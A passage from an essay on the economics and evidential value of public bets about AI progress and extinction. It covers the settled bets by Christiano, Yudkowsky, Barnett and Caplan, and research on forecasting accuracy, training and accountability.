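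Even this formula assumes that each person would otherwise spend the money before any catastrophe. If an optimist would otherwise have invested it, extinction would make the investment as worthless as the pessimist's promise, so the optimist only has to compare the two in a world that survives. Grilo calculated that, at a real return of 5%, one euro in a share fund would grow to 1.20 euros by the time Colbourn has to pay, while the bet would return two euros if Colbourn paid in full. Grilo therefore needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment for the bet to match the fund. This calculation doesn't include the probability of extinction, so somebody who put it at 80% could have made the same bet for the same reason.

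### Cheaper loans and locked-up money

In the comments on Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn had made a bad bet, because he could have borrowed 10,000 euros, given it to PauseAI and paid back about 15,000 four years later. The bet costs 20,000, so anyone who can get such a loan should turn it down, however sure they are that the world will end.

Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but feared the rate might rise above 15%. At a steady 10%, his debt after 3.7 years would have been about 14,200 euros, far less than he owes Grilo.

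Colbourn accepted the bet mainly to show publicly how serious he was. He also thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than twice as much in 2028, and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. Someone who saw no chance of extinction before 2028 could have accepted for any of these reasons. Another commenter complained that bets become less useful as evidence of what people think when people accept bad financial terms for the publicity. Colbourn's openness about his motives reduces that problem in his case, but a reader who knew only the terms of the bet wouldn't know about them.

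A careful pessimist may gain nothing from being paid early. If Colbourn wanted to be sure of repaying Caplan the 500 dollars he would owe, and could earn 5% above inflation, he would have to set aside about 417 dollars on the day he received 250. That would leave him about 167 dollars less to spend before 2030 than without the bet. Yudkowsky made this objection to Colbourn. The bet helps only pessimists who spend the money and trust that they can find the repayment later.

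### The optimist's risk of not being repaid

Pessimists who spend the money may be unable to repay it. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post suggested that Yudkowsky's credit risk was connected to his belief in the danger. People who are sure the world will end in 2029 have little reason to keep savings for 2030, so lending to the most sincere pessimists may be the riskiest.

A moderate risk of default greatly lowers the probability of extinction that a bet implies. In the 2026 bet, an optimist who could earn 5% elsewhere breaks even at a 40% chance of extinction if the pessimist is certain to repay if the world survives. If there is a one-in-four chance that the pessimist won't repay even then, the break-even chance of extinction falls to 20%.

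Colbourn has looked for ways to guarantee larger bets. He owns a rental house, but somebody who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract using it as security would probably not be enforceable. An automatic contract holding cryptocurrency would need to hold far more than the debt in case prices crashed, which would tie up all of that money. Bruce wrote the 2025 agreement as a deed for a conditional gift, hoping this would be easier to enforce than a wager.

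Small bets mostly avoid the difficulty, since most people can pay 500 dollars out of their income. But a commenter on the 2017 post objected that a trivial stake on the most serious question of the age is not a costly signal. The optimist can safely lend only a sum the pessimist would hardly miss, and such a small bet reveals little about how strongly either of them holds their view.

### Only the optimist can win in public

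Caplan can claim to have won his bet with Yudkowsky if the world survives until 2030, but nobody would be left to record the opposite result. A list of completed extinction bets can therefore contain only wins for optimists, so it can't show whether pessimists were well calibrated. Forecasting tournaments that ask about extinction have the same problem.

Survival is also much weaker evidence against the pessimist than a public defeat suggests. Suppose an onlooker thinks the chance of extinction by 2030 is equally likely to be 20% or almost zero. If people are still alive that year, the onlooker's confidence in the 20% figure should fall only from 50% to 44%. The pessimist may also have expected the disaster in 2035. If Yudkowsky lost the bet, the damage to his credibility could be far worse than the loss of 200 dollars, while winning could not make him more credible.

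A pessimist may accept that cost to draw attention to the danger now. Colbourn wanted to bet against someone who dismissed the whole idea of extinction from AI, because he thought this would attract more attention than a bet with someone who shared many of his concerns.

### Caplan's borrowing challenge

When Caplan announced his bet with Colbourn, he added that he had never met anyone worried about extinction who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years. He thought that people who took the risk seriously obviously would. *Loans are bets on doom* tentatively suggests a mortgage that defers as much repayment as possible.

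How much a pessimist should borrow depends on how sure they are. Suppose Kofi has 5 million dollars in savings and future income to spend over 50 years, or 100,000 dollars a year. He learns there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. If every doubling of his spending is worth the same to him, and he can move money between years without paying interest, his best plan is to spend about 182,000 dollars a year for five years and 91,000 a year after that. This would benefit him only as much as a 3% increase in spending every year. If he had to pay 15% interest, a debt would double in five years and he would have no reason to borrow.

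If Kofi puts the chance of extinction at 95%, he should spend about $690,000 a year at first and keep only $34,000 a year for afterwards. If anyone would lend him the money, this would be worth as much to him as spending 2.7 times more every year. Caplan's challenge is therefore strong against people who say they are nearly certain that everyone will die within a few years. It has little force against people who put the chance at 50%, and even less against those who expect extinction eventually but can't say when.

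Pessimists have other reasons not to borrow. Some plan for the world surviving, because only then can their savings help their children. Others would rather spend money on preventing the disaster than on enjoying themselves before it, and some of them doubt more money would help much. Borrowing with no intention of repaying if the world survives is also fraud. A few people do change their finances a little. One AI forecaster who expects AGI soon has described putting off repaying student loans and buying a car on credit instead of with cash.

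### Bets that pay out before a catastrophe

Pessimists can bet on something they expect to happen while people are still alive to collect. In August 2026, three people staked a total of $60,000 on very fast economic growth, against $240,000 from two others. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the first group, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, wins if US output per person rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump would not be enough. The odds imply a 20% probability of such growth.

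Both sides can collect on this bet, but it doesn't test whether AI is deadly. MacAskill's side could win in a world that becomes rich and stays safe. Yudkowsky's view is that AI may have modest economic effects until it suddenly becomes far more capable, so someone who shares it could lose the bet in 2033 and still be right about extinction. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky on world output comes slightly closer to testing the danger, because Karnofsky also wins if output halves, but he could collect after a disaster only if people survived it.

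A bet could instead use direct signs of harm, such as the number of people killed by AI systems, or a fall in world population below 7 billion. Such a bet would test a prediction of growing damage, but not the prediction that an AI will behave well until it can defeat everyone at once, since there may then be no earlier deaths to count. Cowen has suggested betting on falling share prices, but that pays only if other investors become frightened while markets still work, and a pessimist who is a few years early could run out of money first.

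Bets on policy start from the idea that a pessimist has more use for money in a future where governments restrain AI. Suppose Leila thinks there is a 10% chance that a government will ban large new data centres. She expects to have a 90% chance of living to use her winnings if it does, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A contract that pays one dollar after a ban is then worth buying at any price up to

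(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 cents.

Leila can expect to lose a bet nine times out of ten and still judge it worth making. But an onlooker who saw her pay 20 cents could not tell whether she thought a ban was fairly likely or thought the world was in great danger without one. Her calculation is also less certain than it looks, because money might matter less to her if a ban made the world safe and rich than if campaigners had narrowly failed and still had work to do. And whether or not the ban passed, the result of the bet would not show what AI would have done without it.

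A much older bet addresses the disputed claim itself. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post reported paying Yudkowsky 10 dollars in 2008 in return for a promise of 1,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human interests and the world is not destroyed. The bet has no deadline, so it separates the danger of such an AI from the chance that it arrives soon. But the two would still have to agree that the AI was superintelligent and unaligned, and only the commenter could collect after winning, because Yudkowsky wins only if the world is destroyed.

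## What changed when bets on AI were settled

Few bets on AI have finished, but in three of them the losing side has commented publicly on the result. Christiano and Yudkowsky's olympiad bet ended in July 2025. Barnett and Besiroglu conceded theirs in 2023, years before the deadline. Caplan bet Barnett in January 2023 that AI would not soon earn top grades on his economics exams, and by the end of March he thought he would probably lose.

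### One bit of credit for an olympiad gold

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In his 2022 post about the bet, Christiano proposed to keep score in bits. A person gains one bit when an onlooker has reason to double the weight they give that person relative to the other. Yudkowsky's 16% made a gold twice as probable as Christiano's 8% did, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky

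log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. An onlooker who began by trusting the two equally would end up 67% in favour of Yudkowsky after a gold, or 52% in favour of Christiano without one.

The unequal rewards are fair because both men thought a gold unlikely. They also mean that nobody could expect to learn much from the bet. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. At that rate, he would need around twenty independent questions like this one to gain one bit on average.

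Yudkowsky had given a probability of "at least 16%", which left unclear how much credit he would get for a gold. Christiano thought Yudkowsky would want more than one bit, and asked him to name a higher probability in advance if so. At 50%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2.6 bits from a gold but lost 0.9 bits without one. He did not name a higher probability, and Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

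### Before the contest or by the end of the year

The two men had also forecast slightly different events. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano gave an 8% chance to an AI being built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, which in 2025 meant before 15 July. An AI built in October 2025 that solved that year's problems would have satisfied Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

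Christiano tried to clear this up in a long comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would have given a 10% chance of gold if AI developers had until December to attempt the 2025 problems, and at that probability a gold would have been worth only 0.68 bits to Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on an attempt late in the year, Christiano wrote, they hadn't been predicting the same event. The market's rule was to pay out if either man acknowledged success, so traders could have collected on a bet that Christiano did not think he had lost.

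He also said the AI would have to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours and would get no partial credit. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one, or adjust its system after seeing the problems.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Christiano confirmed that the condition had been met, and the market resolved to "yes". The result came early enough to satisfy both wordings, so the two men never had to decide which wording counted.

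Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's but still poor. His Brier score on the question was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85 (lower is better), while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Participants in a large 2022 forecasting tournament had also thought a gold medal was unlikely.

### Was it worth a whole bit?

One reader of Christiano's post thought even one bit was far too much, and would have multiplied Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 1.05 after a gold, rather than 2, because neither man seemed to have put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed. He still liked the formula in general, but moved the advice about doubling into a footnote and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

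The formula assumes that each number follows from the view an onlooker wants to test. Suppose the onlooker thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the gap between 8% and 16% came from the two men's theories of AI, and otherwise treats both theories as implying 12%. Averaged over the two cases, the theories imply probabilities of 11.6% and 12.4% for a gold medal. A gold medal would then favour Yudkowsky's theory by a factor of only 1.07, close to what the reader suggested.

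Much of the gap probably came from elsewhere. Christiano, who had attended the olympiad in 2008, at first thought a gold by 2025 was out of reach, and at one point gave it less than 4%. Within a week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he raised his estimate to 8%. He had at least doubled it although no AI had improved in the meantime, and the remaining difference between him and Yudkowsky was also a factor of two. He later called this a classic case of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are for a machine, and concluded that his early error was not really about AI forecasting.

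Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) questions how much the medal revealed about AI. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five problems that the models solved between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or lower. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US olympiad that spring, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The models of July 2025 therefore had almost no chance to show a new ability. Epoch AI saw progress in reliability, because each model could submit only one answer per problem and left no logical gaps in five proofs.

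That argument compares the medal with what well-informed people knew in June 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky had made their forecasts more than three years earlier, before any of those systems existed, so the bet could still distinguish between their views. But most of the relevant news had arrived before the contest. Before the medal, Christiano wrote that public progress in AI mathematics since the bet had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

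Christiano had also said in 2022 how much an AI gold medal would change his wider views. He would raise his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from about 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff, the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects, from about 30% to 50%. He would raise them less if AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, and that is what happened. The models failed on the sixth problem in 2025. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem, but Yudkowsky had not put a number on it, so Christiano could earn no credit for that forecast.

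Christiano does not appear to have published revised figures since the medal. Even if he had made all the changes he described, he would have remained well short of Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares that September.

### Seven milestones that were too easy

Barnett and Besiroglu made their offer in April 2022 in reply to a LessWrong post. The post put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years at more than 30%, and urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of their seven milestones would arrive by the start of 2026. A reader, Tomás B., accepted for $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 deadline instead and risked $1,500 to win $500.

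Another reader objected that the bet did not contradict the post. The reader argued that someone who agreed with the post would give dangerous AI about a 30% chance, while the bet was worth taking only for someone who gave the milestones more than a 50% chance of being met by the early deadline, or 75% by the late one. Barnett answered that the milestones fell far short of dangerous AI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one.

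How much more depends on what such a person expects if dangerous AI does not come. If they are sure that dangerous AI by 2030 would bring at least two milestones, then to reach 75% overall they must also think the milestones 64% likely without dangerous AI. A person could easily believe the post but think the milestones less likely than that. Some readers did not even accept that dangerous AI would bring the milestones, because they thought an AI could take over the world without being able to wash dishes or drive a car.

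Losing would not contradict Barnett's own position either, since he wrote when he announced the takers that he expected to lose the 2030 bet. He and Besiroglu risked $500 to win $1,500, so they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

That summer a Google model did unexpectedly well on MATH, one of the seven benchmarks, made up of competition problems. Barnett downloaded the problems and read them. Many were routine calculations, and the previous best score of 6.9% had come from a small, old model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. By November he thought he would probably lose, and he later reviewed the milestones one by one.

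| Milestone | Barnett's later assessment |
|---|---|
| Above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test | Guessing already earns 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run that costs $1 billion or passes a very high computing threshold | The existing trend would get there in about three and a half years |
| Above 90% on MATH | About 80% of the problems need no sophisticated insight |
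| Above 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems | Faulty programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes and stacks dishes | Still probably right to bet against it |
| A Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

The bet covered any two of these milestones, so one or two badly chosen ones could lose it. Barnett was shocked at how poor his reasoning looked on nearly all of them and surprised that more people had not bet against him. In a comment on the Manifold market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he explained that he had underestimated how fast AI would progress and had not noticed that he would lose if past trends merely continued.

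Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he did not think he had lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the milestone required more than 80% in each of 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought he would very probably lose and that any win would rest on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both men paid. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if AI turned out to progress more slowly after all. The 2025 olympiad gold met one milestone, and OpenAI's o1 model had by then scored about 95% on a 500-problem sample of MATH.

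Barnett moved his median date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047, and for AI that does very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025. One reader thought this was not enough. The reader argued that Barnett should now accept that AI might become dangerous between 2025 and 2029, because the bet was supposed to test that claim. Barnett replied that his fundamental model hadn't changed, and that regulation, war and other factors could delay the transformation of the world even after impressive software exists.

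Barnett had written in April 2022, before losing the bet, that he saw a huge gap between good benchmark scores and large economic effects, so he did not make up this explanation afterward. He and Besiroglu had chosen benchmarks because they wanted terms that people with different theories of AI could accept, but this choice also meant that losing gave Barnett little reason to give up his theory.

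### From a D to an A

The exam bet began in January 2023, when Caplan reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100 on his labor economics midterm. He took this as support for his suspicion that enthusiasts show only the best AI output. Barnett recalls in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that this reaction surprised him, since ten years earlier a program could rarely give even a coherent answer to an exam question. He challenged Caplan to a bet.

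Caplan and Barnett agreed that by 30 January 2029 Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade it as he would a student. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A or A− on at least five. Tabarrok hears appeals about unfair questions or grading. Caplan explains in *AI Bet!* that Barnett paid his $500 at the start and that Caplan owes $500 if the AI succeeds. The terms don't mention returning the prepayment, but presumably Caplan would do that too, since otherwise Barnett could only get his own money back.

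Caplan based his side of the bet on his estimate that at least 95% of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. He thought enthusiasm for AI looked like "mass hysteria".

In March a reader of Caplan's blog gave GPT-4 the same midterm, and it scored 73, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. Barnett ran the exam separately and gave the model 66, also an A. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He declined to concede because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck.

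His January expectations had implied roughly the reverse. If each of six exams in 2029 had an independent 50% chance of an A, the AI would earn five or more As only 11% of the time. By March he gave that result an 85% to 90% chance, so his odds had changed by a factor of about 50. Even by Christiano's generous estimate, the olympiad gold justified changing them by a factor of two.

Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his published answers, though friends assured him that it hadn't. In April he tried an exam from a new course that had no earlier exams. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the best mark in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan called GPT-4 "the real deal" and compared himself to doubting Thomas.

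There is no public record that Caplan has conceded or paid. He doesn't have to before 2029, and traders on Manifold have given him about a 7% chance of winning. Someone who judged him only by completed bets would therefore have missed his most important change of mind about AI. Barnett credited him with 24 straight wins when they made the bet, and Metaculus still described his streak as unbroken "for now" in 2024, a year after Caplan had written that he would probably lose. Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) at one point expected an announcement around January 2025.

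Caplan remained sceptical about AI's wider effects. In July 2023, he wrote in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett seemed likely to win their bet on the exams, and he made a new bet against him. Barnett wins if world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. Caplan staked $2,000 of a stock index fund against $500, so Barnett breaks even if his chance of winning is 20%. Caplan argued that shortages, distribution and above all politics would hold AI back, and gave building permits as an example. He also repeated a maxim from January, that nothing is as important as it seems while one is thinking about it. In his later bets with Karnofsky and Colbourn, he still doubted that AI would do anything dramatic soon and scoffed at the idea of human extinction, though by April 2026 he granted that AI had advanced much faster than most people expected.

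Caplan has a reasonable case that passing exams and speeding up the world economy are different achievements. But in January he treated one D grade as evidence about AI enthusiasm in general. To be consistent, he should have given the two As at least as much weight against his general scepticism, and his July post gives little sign that he did.

### Evidence first, payment later or never

Money played a small part in these changes of mind. Barnett revised his forecasts months before he paid anybody, Caplan changed his view of the technology without paying anything, and Christiano never had any money at stake. They changed their minds after comparing a new result with something they had written down and finding a gap too large to ignore.

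The bets may still have helped produce that comparison. Christiano looked up old olympiad problems because he had to give Yudkowsky a number. Barnett read the MATH problems closely because he might lose a bet on them, and he regretted not doing so before he offered it. The case is weaker for the bet with Caplan. Caplan had published the exam, the grade and his low opinion of ChatGPT before Barnett challenged him, so GPT-4's A would have embarrassed him even without a bet. The bet probably still gave Barnett and others an extra reason to repeat the test quickly and publicize the result.

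Because the bet was public, Barnett also worried in 2022 that people would use it to call him deeply wrong and that his credibility would "blow up", although he had never been very confident of winning. Readers mostly praised him for betting and for admitting his mistakes. One asked, apparently half in jest, whom to defer to now if they wanted to believe that advanced AI was far away. That reader seems to have taken Barnett's loss as a reason to abandon a whole position, although Barnett himself kept most of his views.

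The people in these three bets are not a fair sample of those who argue about AI. Barnett took part in two of the bets, Caplan more or less promotes betting for a living, and all the losers belong to circles that admire people who admit mistakes. The sample would also miss any bettor who lost and wrote nothing about it. None of the three bets ended the larger disagreement, but even if they were a random sample, that result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with bets ending such disagreements up to 63% of the time.

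The losers had all bet against fast progress, as had Vitor, who lost the bet on image generators that Astral Codex Ten reported. People who expect rapid progress might defend their larger theory just as firmly after losing, or even more firmly, since they can always say the breakthrough is a year or two late. The bet between Marcus and Brundage, which ends in December 2027, could provide an example if Brundage loses.

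## Experiments on accountability, feedback and training

Barnett and Caplan rethought some of their views on AI after results went against them, but we can't tell from their cases whether betting makes people better forecasters, because both chose to bet and nobody knows how well they would have forecast otherwise. A better test assigns people at random to different treatments and scores them on many questions. Psychologists have run large experiments of this kind, but most used questions about politics and economics, and almost none concerned AI.

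A group's forecasts can become more accurate without anyone getting better at forecasting. Suppose half of the members have an expected Brier score of 0.20 and the rest have 0.30. If the organizers keep only the better half, the average drops from 0.25 to 0.20. Combining forecasts can have the same effect. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a person who says 50% and a person who says 90% both have an expected score of 0.25, while the average of their forecasts has an expected score of 0.21. People often mistake these effects, selection and aggregation, for improvement in individual forecasters' skill.

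### Tetlock's study of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. They made 82,361 predictions, according to a passage that ayjay (2010) quotes. Collins, in a summary of the book, explains that the experts rated three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25%, or in between, on a scale from 0 to 10. Other accounts mention about 28,000 predictions, probably because they count each set of three ratings as one prediction.

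The experts did badly, and Harford (2018) thinks "nobody knows anything" is only a modest oversimplification of the results (*Why good forecasters become better people*). According to Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points. The gap was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts in the experts' own fields, and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside them. Specialists were no more accurate than people forecasting outside their field.

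Tetlock's study couldn't show whether the experts could have forecast better. Moore and colleagues point out that the experts had no training in using probabilities, no reward for accuracy, little practice and no quick feedback.

Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many. In its summary of the book, CXO Advisory reports that the best forecasters were moderate foxes, while the media preferred hedgehogs because they sounded more decisive. But a hedgehog who tried to think like a fox would not necessarily forecast better, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

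Tetlock also tested how experts reacted to being wrong. He asked them beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own theory was right, and how likely it was if a rival's theory was. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory, and gives an event a 70% chance if the theory is right and a 30% chance if the rival is. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%.

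Christiano's method of scoring the olympiad bet in bits uses the same rule. Experts whose forecasts failed tended to change their minds less than they should have by their own numbers, and hedgehogs were especially reluctant to change theirs.

Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe forecasters who explain a miss by insisting that they were almost right, or wrong only about the timing. Some of these excuses are true, so an onlooker can't assume that any particular one is false. But a forecaster who discounts failures because they were close should also discount successes that were close, which people seldom volunteer to do.

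### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and ran experiments on its volunteers during the competition.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Volunteers could update their probabilities at any time. They received a small payment that didn't depend on accuracy, but they could see their Brier scores, and leaderboards listed the best forecasters by name.

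In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive no training, a 45-minute lesson in probability, or a lesson of similar length in imagining different scenarios. The probability lesson taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or join an online team of up to 25. A separate group traded on a prediction market.

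In the second year the researchers kept the most effective treatments. They also put the best 2% of the first year's forecasters, 60 people whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams. The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The published scores use the doubled version of the Brier score, so the table halves them.

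| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Team, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle weeks, training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork improved the scores of untrained people by about 18%. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) puts the gain from training at between 6% and 11% in each year of the tournament, which is a good result for a lesson of about an hour. But the passage of time helped more. The scores of untrained people working alone improved from 0.23 to 0.13 between the first and last weeks, as news arrived and the deadline approached.

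Better forecasting methods can still do worse on a single question. In September 2011 the tournament's organizers asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often this had happened before, and lowered their probability as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, and the organizers counted this as a "yes". Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. This looks like a close call, and the trained teams' advantage showed only across the other questions.

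Teams may have helped partly through aggregation, because members who moved towards their teammates' forecasts would have cancelled out some of their own errors. In the first year, people who worked alone but saw the spread of other forecasts also did better than people who saw no other forecasts. The researchers kept team members in teams the following year, so they could not tell whether those members had become better at forecasting alone.

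The teams were also unusual. Moore and colleagues note that the members were not friends or coworkers, met only online, and had no goal except accuracy. In earlier experiments, discussion often made groups more extreme or more confident. A team at an AI company might behave more like those groups, since its members have bosses and careers to consider.

### What happened to overconfidence

A better Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration. Moore and colleagues measured overconfidence directly, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. They compared the probability each person gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened. They left out the superforecasters.

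| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training more than halved overconfidence among people working alone, mainly by making them less confident. Teams were right more often but also slightly more confident, and teamwork without training did not reduce overconfidence by a statistically significant amount.

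This is among the best experimental evidence that training can improve calibration, but better calibration accounts for little of the improvement in Brier scores. Being 4.3 points too confident in every forecast on a yes-or-no question adds only about 0.002 to the score, while training improved scores by about 0.015 in the table's middle weeks. Most of the improvement must have come from better discrimination, or from reducing errors in both directions, which cancel out in an average.

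People in every group were still overconfident when they claimed certainty. They gave an outcome a 100% chance in 7.8% of their forecasts and were right in only 84% of those cases. When they said 95%, they were right 90% of the time. Many of the worst errors came from people who claimed certainty soon after a question opened.

Even the untrained people working alone were much less overconfident than Tetlock's experts, and their overconfidence was below the 9-point average in a review of earlier studies. Moore and colleagues could not say why. Everyone in the tournament received scores, volunteered for the work and answered questions with clear outcomes, so comparing the four groups can't show which of these helped.

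### Superforecasters and selection

Superforecasters had by far the best scores, but some of their lead came from selection, because the researchers had chosen them for their earlier scores instead of assigning people at random. They also had each other as teammates and worked harder, updating their forecasts so often that they averaged 7.8 per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. To separate these effects, the researchers would have had to leave a random half of the top 60 in ordinary teams.

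Choosing the people with the best scores usually selects lucky forecasters as well as skilled ones. If 1,600 people guessed the answers to ten toss-up questions, one or two of them would probably get every answer right. The next year they would do no better than anyone else. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that superforecasters avoided this decline two years in a row. Their scores must therefore have partly reflected skill, though working in elite teams may also have offset a decline. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) likewise found that skill was consistent over time among 743 of the tournament's participants. The better forecasters tended to score higher on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

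An organization that wants good forecasts can therefore gain a lot by finding the right people. *Crowd Prediction Systems* finds large benefits from using elite forecasters, but it also says that identifying them takes thousands of people answering hundreds of questions over several years. Until AGI arrives, an organization can only use this method to select people who are good at other questions, and hope that their skill carries over to forecasting AGI.

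### Noise and averaging

The project's researchers later used a statistical model to explain why training, teams and elite teams had helped. The model separates three sources of error. Bias pushes forecasts in one direction, noise scatters them randomly, and a lack of information leaves forecasters unable to tell which events will happen. For example, a forecast that moves from 60% one morning to 75% the next, though the forecaster has learned nothing in between, shows noise.

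The researchers designed the training to reduce biases such as overconfidence, but Mellers and colleagues (2023) report that more than half of the gain from all three treatments came from less noise, or random scatter in the forecasts. Commoncog quotes Ville Satopää, who helped develop the model, as finding that only teamwork reduced bias, while both teamwork and elite teams added information. Noise can make people look overconfident, because it sometimes pushes their forecasts close to 0% or 100% without evidence, so these findings may be consistent with the result that training halved overconfidence.

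Averaging many forecasts also removes noise, and in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that this accounts for almost all of the accuracy gained from simple averages. Training and averaging are therefore partly substitutes. In the tournament's fourth year, the average forecast of a trained group was no more accurate than that of an untrained one, even though training still helped individuals. A newspaper that relies on one commentator has more to gain from training than a website that averages a thousand people's forecasts.

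Averages can also be too cautious. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that justifies raising the probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence should say 84%. The Good Judgment Project corrected for this by moving its averages away from 50%, for instance from 70% to 90%. Elite teams did not need the correction because their members had already shared what they knew.

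### When accountability helps

Having to answer for their claims can make people think harder, as advocates of betting expect, but experiments show that the effect depends on whom people answer to and when they learn they will have to. In 1987, Tetlock and Jae Il Kim asked people to predict how others had responded to a personality test. Those who expected to have to justify their predictions were more accurate, and their confidence was more realistic.

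*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, which reports a 1989 experiment, distinguishes three reactions to being held accountable. People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards that view. People who don't know, and who haven't yet taken a position, consider objections in advance. People who are already committed to a position spend most of their effort defending it. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that answering for something they can't undo makes people "more extreme and more rigid".

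In a 1999 review of this research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking when people learn about it before forming an opinion and do not know what their audience believes. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to question them, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular conclusion. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis cites the review in arguing that agencies should test accountability reforms in controlled trials before relying on them.

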